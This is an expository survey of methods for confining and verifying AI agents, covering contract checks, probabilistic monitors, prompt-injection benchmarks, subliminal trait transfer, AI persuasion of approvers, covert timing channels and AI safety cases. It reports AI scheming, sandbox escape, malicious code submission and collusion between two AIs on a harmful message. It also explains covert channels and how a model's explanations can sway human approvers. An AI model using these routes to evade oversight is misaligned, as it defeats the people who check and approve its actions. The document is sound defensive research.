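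Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, add two things to each component's assumption and guarantee: a list of fields that the component must leave unchanged, and the conditions under which it may change others. To replace the merchant's name, it needs a statement signed by a trusted directory that links this name to this account. Zheng and Yang give seven conditions for a safe chain:

1. Trusted authorities have signed the task's original permissions.
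2. Each component's assumptions follow from guarantees established earlier in the chain.
3. Every security-relevant field stays the same, or independent evidence justifies the change.
4. No component widens the permissions without a new grant, and untrusted data can determine a protected field only with a signed release for that value.
5. The final permit names exactly the action that will run.
6. Immediately before the action, the last component checks that the permit is still valid and unused.
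7. No other route leads to the same kind of effect.

They prove by induction along the chain that, if these conditions hold and nobody breaks the cryptography, every protected effect has a verifiable line of evidence back to the original permissions, whatever the language model proposes. The last of these conditions resembles the isolation assumption for the travel agent, since a single unguarded route defeats the rest of the chain.

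The theorem shows that someone with authority permitted the payment and that it reached the account named by the directory, but it does not cover the payment's consequences. If the directory is wrong, the chain carries the error through to the payment. The proof applies to the mathematical model, and Zheng and Yang have not verified that their Python program matches it.

### When the checks themselves may be wrong

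A program that looks for personal data in a file will sometimes miss it, and a rule that treats the program's answer as certain ignores those misses. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed call violates a policy, given everything the agent has done so far.

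Suppose file A contains sensitive data with a probability of 90 per cent and file B with a probability of 20 per cent. The agent runs a redaction tool on file A, which fails 10 per cent of the time, then combines the two files and wants to send the result to another company. Sensitive data can survive in file A only if the file contained some and the tool failed, so the probability is at most the smaller of the two numbers. In the worst case, the problems in the two files never occur together, and the probabilities add up:

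$$\min(0.9,\,0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.$$

If all these events were independent, the probability would be only 27.2 per cent, and a company that blocks calls with a risk of 30 per cent or more would let this one through. Assuming independence can understate the risk by much more. It implies that running the same redaction tool twice on the same file reduces the risk of failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but if the tool misses the same passage each time, the risk is still 10 per cent.

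The exact calculation considers $2^n$ combinations for $n$ yes-or-no facts, which soon becomes too slow. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that its result is never lower than the exact worst-case risk. So the method may block an acceptable call, but it never permits one whose worst-case risk exceeds the limit.

The guarantee still depends on error rates that engineers supply, usually from tests, and the theorem assumes that an attacker cannot influence those rates. The bound also becomes useless in long runs, because small risks add up in the worst case, as they did for the hundred contracts at 99 per cent. Engineers can improve the bound only if they know something about how the errors are related. Otherwise, the monitor has to stop the agent or ask a person.

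### What the benchmark scores measure

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks the system blocked.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
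| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45 per cent when the rules were only in the prompt, but was still 98 per cent with ContrAgent. The comparison favours systems that can express the rules precisely, and the benchmark supplies its rules in structured form.

On AgentDojo, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. Xiao and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded runs, so the agent could not react to a blocked call. A version with rules learned from the attacks reduced the rate to 0.79 per cent, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 per cent involved no harmful tool call, so no contract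 over tool calls could have stopped them.

The other two benchmarks used finished recordings. ContrAgent identified unsafe behaviour in 571 records with 97 per cent precision and found 87 per cent of the unsafe cases. In customer-service conversations with Claude 3.7, the model achieved the right outcome in all four attempts for 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the area. It completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule, but almost all its successful runs broke the same one, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking that rule matters less than issuing an unauthorised refund.

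Zheng and Yang report no harmful effects in 2,560 simulated attacks. Their program completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones to a person. They generated the attacks from 32 kinds of fault they had designed, and no language model took part. The results show that the program enforces its own rules, but not how often it would fail in use. Both researchers co-founded ZAST.AI, which shares the software's copyright with them. Their test of an incomplete version is more informative. That version checked requests at the gateway and tied the final permit to an exact action, but it still allowed harm in 65.6 per cent of the attacks because it did not check what happened in between.

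The probabilistic method caught every violation in two collections of agent recordings, and at least 98 per cent of the calls it blocked were real violations. A method that assumed independence caught only 60 per cent in one of the tests. The average check took between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. But a "violation" was a call whose exact worst-case risk exceeded a chosen limit, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates at random. They also left out the most complex cases, for which they could not calculate the exact answer. The scores therefore measure how good the approximation is, not how often real agents leak data.

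### Several agents at once

None of these theorems covers several agents acting at the same time on shared resources. Ciliberto and colleagues treat one agent under one agreement and leave shared resources and subcontractors to a second paper. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also follow a single agent's actions.

ContrAgent can test whether one agent reads data that another has written, but it treats the other agents' actions as part of the environment. Xiao and colleagues call their contracts a first step towards composition and refinement. Zheng and Yang test delegation between agents as one of four areas, and their fourth condition prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has. But their theorem covers only one request along one chain, and their program keeps its records in memory, without the delays and partial failures of a real network.

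Two earlier systems come closer in some respects. FORGE enforces authorisation rules across several agents, but according to Ciliberto and colleagues it guarantees only that the agents obey the rules, so someone must separately show that obeying the rules is safe. They also mention *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which gives results on combining probabilistic contracts under assumptions about how agents drift from their rules and recover.

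A single-agent proof can allow for other agents if something limits what they do. Suppose two agents share a bank account with 3,000 euros, and the second can withdraw at most 1,000. The first agent's tool models can include those withdrawals, and the clauses in its agreement can keep 1,000 euros in reserve. The second agent's limit is an assumption in that agreement, so either the bank or an Airlock that controls the second agent must guarantee it.

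## What can an interface specification leave out?

The proofs about the tank could treat the model's output as just a number because a valve responds only to the number's size. Other receivers respond to much more. Suppose the water company stores a year of valve settings and sells the file to a firm that trains language models. Every setting was between 0 and 10 litres and within the tank's limits, so nobody broke a contract. But the contracts cover only the numbers' effect on the tank, not their effect on a language model trained on the file.

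### Numbers that pass on a preference

Experiments on *subliminal learning* give a reason to care about such a file. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, it had four steps:

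1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, under the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent. The filter in the second step enforces a strict interface specification, and every number that reached the student satisfied it.

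In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists of numbers with random lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another model family. Part of the signal can therefore be in the frequencies, where a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect it.

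Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between independently trained models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named cats in 1.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

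In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that a shared base makes transfer between models far stronger but is not necessary for it. The precaution suggested by the earlier results, never training a model on the output of another model with the same base, is therefore not enough. The study compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student shared a base, 97 per cent of the Pythia students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points, but the largest increase in that group was 61.1 points. The evidence comes mainly from small models, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training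 that the student's general language ability suffered.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues observed it under both kinds of training. The effect also usually weakened or disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training.

That sensitivity is little comfort to someone who has to test the student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, built chains of ten models, each trained only on filtered numbers from the one before. The original teachers named owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent, while the untreated base model never did in 300 attempts. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but measurements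 of its internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. A tester who used only that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. (The researchers chose two of their three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so a typical chain may carry less.)

Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences for animals, and no known method predicts which traits will transfer. Engineers can still apply Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must also be confined. Here, that means treating any model trained on the untrusted model's output as untrusted, even if the output was only digits.

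### People who read the output

Many safety arguments include a person who approves the model's proposals. For example, a contract might require approval before every refund. If the model also writes the explanation that the approver reads, it can influence the approval without violating the contract.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strong this influence can be. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, and rated the policy again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and prepared for hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, talking to an AI raised the amount people gave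 to charity from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Requiring the AI to tell the truth would probably not remove this influence. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were also bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

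*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that suggests a much smaller danger. The experiment assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world.

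In both experiments, people changed their minds when they discussed a topic with an AI, but the experiments differed in how often this happened. An operator who must read the model's reasons before approving an action is more like a participant in the open conversation than a chatbot user who rarely mentions economics. Neither study tested such operators, who have expertise and a duty to be sceptical, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

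When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. That decay is reassuring for an election, but it makes no difference for an approval, because the operator only has to be convinced until they press the button.

### Code that passes its tests

When a model writes a program, the output is text, and the specification usually requires that the program compile and pass its tests. But once somebody runs it, the program is a new component with its own inputs, outputs and authority. It may keep running for years after the company has switched off the model and its monitor.

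Suppose a model writes a new version of the clip for the tank. The program receives the level reading as a 32-bit number and computes the right limits for every reading except one, for which it allows any inflow. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that reading. The program might also do things that no test of its answers would reveal, such as opening a network connection or slowing down other programs on the same computer.

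*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, warns that a program generated by a model can look plausible but subtly change the meaning of the program it replaces. It recommends letting the model propose programs freely and checking each one independently. This approach is called *translation validation*, in which engineers check every output of a translator against its source instead of proving the whole translator correct. If the check fails, the model can use the counterexample to try again.

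This works well for the clip because its specification is a short formula, and a proof covers all 4.3 billion readings. However, a model may also have written the formal specification, which can be consistent without capturing what the engineers wanted. And a proof that two programs compute the same answers does not cover the network connections they open or the processor time they use, so the new program needs its own isolation.

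In July 2026, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Outputs that return as data

A model's outputs can also change the data its developers later use to run or retrain it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of lending, where future data may include only loans that a model helped to approve. If the model wrongly rejects everybody from one district, the data will contain no repayment records from that district with which to correct the error.

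Forecasts can even help to make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated companies whose profits depend partly on what an AI predicts. A company that would earn 6 without any forecast earns

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 f$$

if the AI publishes a forecast of $f$. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 7.8. Now suppose that the developers retrain the AI on this result, so that it next predicts 7.8. The profit rises to 8.88, and further rounds bring both the forecast and the profit towards 10.5. There, a contract that requires accurate forecasts holds perfectly, although the forecast has raised the profit by 75 per cent. The better the AI scores on accuracy in this example, the greater its influence.

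Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses loops of this kind. Let $f^*$ be the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the weights of that part and of the current prediction $f_t$. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t.$$

If $\beta$ is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$, which is how 6 becomes 10.5. A similar condition applies to errors that travel round a control loop. If $\beta$ is above 1, predictions usually grow without limit, but developers can prevent this by adding a large enough penalty for big predictions. Hardt proves that the predictions then settle on a multiple of $f^*$. If the model's influence is equally strong for every company, the predictions would rank the companies correctly even though the absolute numbers were wrong.

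The same paper treats language models that learn from a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If the previous model generates a share $\lambda$ of each new training set, each round multiplies the model's deviation from the real data by $\lambda$. With 90 per cent generated text, about 35 per cent of the original deviation is left after ten rounds and less than 1 per cent after 44. With generated text alone, the deviation never shrinks. If the company keeps all its old data, the deviation shrinks very slowly. When a tenth of each addition is real, halving the deviation takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have passed.

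These results suggest that runaway feedback is less likely than it may seem, but they assume that every kind of question stays in the data and that the model learns each one exactly. They don't cover subliminal learning, because the students learned a preference for wolves or owls from data without any questions about animals.

Engineers can break the loop by choosing which data go back into training. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small, random share of the AI's answers from everyone and training it only on those cases. The AI then learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the example, it would keep predicting 6, so retraining would not amplify its influence. But whenever people read the forecast, the profit would be 7.8, so the forecast would be wrong.

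### The same word on both sides

The proof can fail even when the receiver is an ordinary program with a contract, because the output's meaning can change before it reaches the receiver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that contracts are insufficient when an interface does not preserve the meaning they depend on.

For example, a camera model that looks for pedestrians might have a contract that lets it answer "present", "absent" or "unknown", and guarantees that any "absent" answer is correct. A converter then turns these answers into a list of detected objects for the route planner.

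1. The sun dazzles the camera, and the model correctly answers "unknown".
2. The converter has no detected object to report, so it sends an empty list.
3. The planner's contract assumes that an empty list means an empty road, and the planner lets the car continue.

The list has the right format, and the model and the planner each meet their own contract. But the engineers proved one condition for the model and assumed a different one for the planner, and the list's format hid the difference. They therefore applied the assume-guarantee rule, which is sound, to premises that do not match.

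The model's answer was true, but the information disappeared between two components, whereas in a failure of fidelity a record misdescribes the world from the start. Units, coordinate systems and times can also disappear between components. If a car moves at 20 metres per second and a distance estimate arrives half a second late without a time stamp, a planner that treats it as current will be wrong by 10 metres.

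The research agenda therefore proposes that an interface specify more than matching types. It should define its vocabulary, units, period of validity and measure of uncertainty, record where each piece of information came from, and have an explicit way to report "unknown". Each conversion also creates its own proof obligation. For the converter above, engineers would have to prove that it sends an empty list only when the model has output "absent". The converter does not meet this condition, so they would find the flaw before the car reached a road. This kind of obligation is much harder to state when one language model summarises a document for another, because nobody has formally defined everything the summary should preserve.

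### Would a narrower interface help?

If free text and long lists of numbers can carry so much unintended influence, engineers could allow the model to send only a few bits. Each bit has two possible values, so a message of $k$ bits can take at most

$$2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2 = 2^k$$

different forms. Ten bits allow 1,024 messages, which might each stand for one maintenance procedure. Engineers can sometimes check all of them. They have to show that, from every safe state, each message leads to another safe state, and safety then follows by the same induction as for the tank.

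Ordinary text has far too many possible messages for such a check. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{150}$ messages of 50 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested roughly this restriction by limiting their AI to the length and speed of human messages. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. That removed its advantage over debaters who had practised against it, but those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points.

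The induction also requires a receiver whose states and reactions the engineers can describe. They cannot do this for a person, so messages that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine engineers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask one AI for the first half and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Both AIs may gain from cooperating on a harmful message. The engineers can remove that incentive if they can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

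### How much harm can one bit do?

Suppose the tank has an emergency drain that releases 60 litres at once, and the model can send a single bit that opens it. With 50 litres in the tank, that bit is enough to empty it. If $h(m)$ is the harm that follows from message $m$, the worst case is

$$\max_{m} h(m),$$

and the number of bits limits only how many messages there are to compare. It does not limit how harmful any of them can be, which is the reason for Schroeder de Witt's warning about single bits.

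A narrow interface is useful because the engineers can check the effect of every message. With only two messages, they will quickly discover that one of them empties the tank. They can then remove it or add a lock that keeps the drain shut below 60 litres. The narrow interface doesn't help if they skip the check because one bit seems harmless.

The check must also include the effects of people's reactions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions that let the AI make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. An AI that picks one of 1,024 companies as next week's best investment sends only 10 bits, but investors who trust it may buy the shares and drive up the price.

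### Bits that nobody declared

A model may also send more bits than the specification accounts for. Suppose it may answer only "yes" or "no" but can choose which of the 1,000 milliseconds in a second to answer in. If another program can measure that time to the millisecond, the model has 2,000 distinguishable signals, which carry about 11 bits instead of 1. Staying silent would be one more signal.

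Engineers can close this channel with a program outside the model that releases every answer at a fixed time and replaces a missing answer with "no". But the model might also signal through its power consumption, the load on a shared processor or the error messages in a log. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could list every such channel, and coupling through the physical process adds others that involve no message. The count of $2^k$ therefore holds only with evidence of isolation.

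### The price of a short list

A model that can send only 10 bits cannot write a program, draft a letter or explain a fault that nobody anticipated. Somebody also has to prepare and check the list of answers it chooses from. At one hour per answer, the 1,024 answers that 10 bits allow would take about seven months of full-time work, and the more than one million that 20 bits allow would take about 600 years.

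Hackenburg and colleagues observed a similar drawback in their conversations. Restricting the AI's messages made it less persuasive, but also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale.

Companies can reduce the drawbacks of a narrow interface by choosing carefully where to put it. For example, a model could write pages of diagnosis inside its own subsystem and send only the number of a maintenance procedure across the boundary. The diagnosis can then affect the machinery only through that number. But if the model picks an unexpected procedure, an engineer will want to read the diagnosis before carrying out the procedure, and the model's influence is then no longer limited to the number's 10 bits.

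## What may an AI safety case claim from confinement?

Before a company installs a confined model, someone must decide whether the evidence for its confinement is good enough. In aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, engineers present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model therefore applies only to a particular use of it.

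### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three ingredients of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a particular object. *Evidence*, such as a proof, a test result or an inspection record, establishes facts. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. Engineers also record *defeaters*, reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong.

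A safety case for the tank could begin like this:

- **Claim:** The tank never overflows, whichever model chooses the inflow.
- **Argument:** The clip limits every inflow, the gauge reads correctly, the outlet stays open, and nothing else adds water.
- **Evidence:** The proof about the clip, calibration records for the gauge, an inspection of the outlet, and a list of programs with access to the valve.
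- **Defeater:** A maintenance program adds a litre after the clip has done its work.

Engineers can answer this defeater by removing the program's access to the valve. If they can't answer a defeater, it stays in the safety case as an open doubt, and whoever approves the system must decide whether to accept the doubt.

### A safety case shaped like the aircraft

Safety cases for aircraft traditionally covered one fixed configuration. Integrated modular avionics makes this impractical, because engineers can add, replace or move functions throughout the aircraft's life. There are far too many possible configurations to argue that each one is safe, and writing a new safety case after each change would remove the flexibility engineers wanted. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the safety case into modules that match the modules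 of the system.

Each module of the safety case has an interface that lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it uses, the operating conditions it assumes and the claims it needs from other modules. Kelly compares this with Jones's rely- and guarantee-conditions for programs. Two modules fit together if one supports a claim that the other needs and their evidence and assumptions are consistent. The engineers record the match in a contract. They can then rewrite the argument inside a module without changing the modules connected to it, as long as it still supports the agreed claims.

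Checking that the modules' assumptions are consistent is the hard part. If one module's argument holds for operating temperatures of 10 to 20 degrees and another's holds for 20 to 30, both hold only at 20 degrees. Other conflicts are harder to spot, such as when a fault analysis in one module relies on two devices failing independently, but a system model in another shows that one device depends on the other.

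In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly treats partitioning as shared infrastructure. If one application overwrites another's memory, the interaction is unintentional, and the means of preventing it don't depend on what either application is for. Engineers can therefore argue "once-for-all" that the platform prevents such interference, for instance by citing the memory management unit and the scheduler. Kelly calls this a "backplane" argument, after the board that other circuit boards plug into.

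Intentional interactions take more work. When application A sends a number to application B, engineers can argue once that the data bus won't corrupt it. But whether A might send the wrong number depends on A, so they have to examine that for each configuration.

Kelly's example safety case for modular avionics has 14 modules. If engineers modify application A and its module keeps the same interface, the other 13 can stay as they are. Adding an application requires one new module and changes to two existing ones. A change to memory management is much more disruptive because it can undermine the claims about interference that the applications' modules rely on.

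If application A were an AI model, a company could replace the model without revisiting the safety argument for the whole platform. But Kelly warns that safety is not a "sum of parts" property. Two teams may each assume that the other has dealt with a hazard, so at least one module of the safety case has to cover how the parts interact.

### Parts sold without a known use

An operating system vendor doesn't know which aircraft its customers will build. Kelly describes vendors who sell "certification packs" of raw evidence and leave customers to assemble the argument. He would prefer that vendors work out which claims customers are likely to need, such as that programs can't disturb each other's memory, and supply each claim with its argument, evidence and conditions.

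Several industries already have rules for this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point to three standards:

- **ISO 26262**, for road vehicles, has the *Safety Element out of Context*, a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how carmakers will use the part, and each carmaker checks that they hold in its own vehicle.
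- **IEC 61508**, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a *safety manual* that tells customers how to use a part and within which limits.
- **EN 50129**, for railway signalling, has *safety application conditions*, which anyone who installs the product must meet.

The railway standard also reserves a section of every safety case for related safety cases. Kelly gives the example of a new signalling scheme that includes a points machine, the device that moves the rails at a junction. The scheme's safety case can refer to a safety case for using such machines at that type of junction, which can in turn refer to the manufacturer's safety case.

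All three practices resemble a contract $(A, G)$. The conditions of use are the assumption $A$, the claim about the part is the guarantee $G$, and the customer has to show that $A$ holds. A company selling a clip with the tightened limits could guarantee that any tank like the one in the example stays in range, provided that the gauge is never off by more than 2 litres and nothing else operates the valve.

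### A robot maker and a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues tried to build a safety case for an AI component in the same way. Over 12 weeks, a team of four acted out the decisions of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team chose this older model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it. In that case, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its users don't share.

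RobotCorp could not build on this safety case, for three reasons. It covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. It also concerned "severe harm", which an earlier review took to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp would accept at most $10 million in losses and no deaths. Finally, it had unresolved defeaters, some of which its authors had identified. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case was presented as an argument about the model's inability but was really one about controls.

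The team therefore started its own. The top claim was that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, counting any later harm from robots that contain its code. They divided this risk between malicious people, the agent's mistakes and scheming:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Adding the limits in this way is valid even if the three kinds of harm are related.

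Part of the argument about scheming relies on confinement. Physical limits on the robot's output hold whatever the software does. The agent cannot write to safety-critical settings or change the environment in which other tools check its code. Every change must match an approved requirement, and a further check screens for harmful behaviour assembled from several innocent-looking changes. Two people review any change that affects safety. They don't see the agent's explanation on their first pass, which limits the agent's chance to persuade them.

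The team never finished the safety case. Nearly all the evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered", and nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team eventually stopped asking whether to use the agent and asked instead whether to pay for further work on the controls. The exercise shows how much work falls to a customer, but it can't show that the controls would succeed.

Barrett and colleagues report that developers of frontier models do not currently supply component safety cases that their customers can build on. They examined only one published case in detail, and a developer may share more with a large customer in private. Still, RobotCorp's difficulties would be the same for any customer who has only public documents. They recommend that developers supply three things with each model:

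- the conditions under which claims about the model hold, and what the customer must do to meet them;
- the known ways in which the model can fail or attack, with an analysis of how reliable it is;
- results of capability tests for an exact configuration, so that customers can judge how strong an adversary their controls must withstand.

The last item matters because Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. As capabilities grow, safety cases would have to rely more on confinement and other controls.

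### Should anyone divide up an AI safety case?

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a set of templates for AI safety cases, based on a review of 112 studies. Engineers can combine several chains of claims, arguments and evidence, such as one about the system's architecture and another about safeguards against misuse. The templates distinguish between limits imposed from outside the model and limits in the model itself. For example, "the system cannot connect to the internet" is a claim about outside controls if a firewall blocks the connection, but a claim about the model's behaviour if the model has merely learned to refuse. Confinement can support only claims about outside controls.

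In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues objected to some of the ways researchers had proposed to divide safety cases for frontier models. They think a separate "pretraining safety case", for example, would hide how decisions at one stage of development affect the others. They also criticise arguments that begin once the model is finished and rest on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, they point out, is safe because of decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one step. They want developers to start from a list of hazards and show how each stage, from training to retirement, reduces them.

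This objection is compatible with component safety cases for customers. Feakins and colleagues oppose splitting the development of one model into stages, whereas Barrett and colleagues want to separate the supplier's model from the customer's system. Both groups want engineers to list hazards first. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that Google DeepMind assumed in its argument that harmful scheming requires stealth and situational awareness, without first listing the ways harm could occur.

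The sharper disagreement is about how far older methods apply to AI. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so a safety case has to rely more on observed behaviour and change as new results arrive. Feakins and colleagues reply that established methods remain suitable, and that no other safety-critical industry would accept tests of a finished product without an account of how it was made. If they are right, a customer's own tests cannot replace the developer's part of the safety case, because the customer did not see the training.

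A confinement argument avoids some of this dispute because the proof about the clip covers every number the model could send, regardless of its training. But the demand to start from hazards still applies in full, because without a list of hazards engineers don't know which property to prove or which channels to close.

### Six claims for a confined model

Suppose the water company wants to claim that the level stays between 0 and 100 litres with any model. It needs to support six smaller claims, which overlap substantially with Rushby's proof duties and the assumptions behind the Airlock. The table gives an example of each for the tank.

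| Claim | What it means for the tank | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The model can act only by sending a number to the clip | Proofs about the kernel, an audit of its configuration, and attempts to break out | The model obtains a password for the valve |
| Downstream tolerance | The level stays in range whatever number arrives, or if none does | The proof about the clip, and measurements of its timing | The clip uses a reading that is one step old |
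| Complete interface | The engineers know everyone and everything that receives the model's output | A hazard analysis of the whole plant, and records of where data go | Somebody sells the stored settings as training data |
| Faithful records | The gauge is never more than 2 litres wrong | Calibration, and comparison with a gauge of a different design | The gauge sticks |
| Adequate property | Keeping the level in range prevents the harm that matters | The hazard analysis, and a review by people who depend on the water | Firefighters need water when the level is at 0 |
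| Validity after updates | The other five claims hold for the versions now in use | A record of every version and setting, and repeated checks after changes | The supplier replaces the model without notice |

The firefighters can run out of water even if nothing fails. If the model always sends 0, the level reaches 0 and stays there, which the property allows. The company could fix this by requiring a reserve of 20 litres, but only if somebody thinks of fires before writing the property.

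An incomplete interface is easy to overlook because the rest of the argument can still look sound. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case holds only because its writers narrowed the system's boundary. If the company draws the boundary around the tank, the sale of its data does not appear in the analysis.

If all six claims hold, the company may claim that the level in this plant stays in range with any model, given these versions of everything else. This does not entitle it to claim that the model is safe, because the same model could flood another plant that has no clip. The argument also does not show that the model will manage the water well.

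Updates affect the six claims differently. When the supplier sends a new model, the proof about the clip still applies because it didn't depend on the old one. So does a proof about the kernel, if the configuration stays the same. But if part of the evidence for isolation is that the old model failed to break out, that is weak evidence that a more capable one would fail too. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI as evidence that AI agents may break out of sandboxes, although they see it mainly as a failure of security engineering. The interface may also change, for instance if the new model adds explanations and the operators start to read them.

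Under RobotCorp's rule, if anyone changes the model version, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. This works only if RobotCorp knows about the change, and Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model outside the customer's control. A company that relies on such a rule therefore needs a fixed model version or advance notice of updates. Even then, the rule does not affect code in robots already sold. RobotCorp plans to audit those robots after any confirmed case of scheming and recall them if necessary.

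### Adding up the doubts

A real safety case has many more than six claims, and engineers are rarely certain of any of them. Suppose the conclusion needs ten claims to be true, the engineers are 99 per cent confident in each, and the doubts are independent. Their confidence that all ten are true is then

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904,$$

or about 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident in the conclusion, they would need about 99.9 per cent for each claim.

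If the doubts are related but each 99 per cent is correct, the worst-case rule for probabilistic contracts gives 90 per cent, which is hardly lower. The result could even be as high as 99 per cent, if all ten claims would fail for the same reason. The greater danger is a shared cause that nobody included in the individual figures. Suppose the engineers reached all ten figures by assuming that the record of the system's configuration is accurate, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it isn't. If a wrong record leaves the conclusion without support, their confidence falls to

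$$0.95 \times 0.904 \approx 0.86.$$

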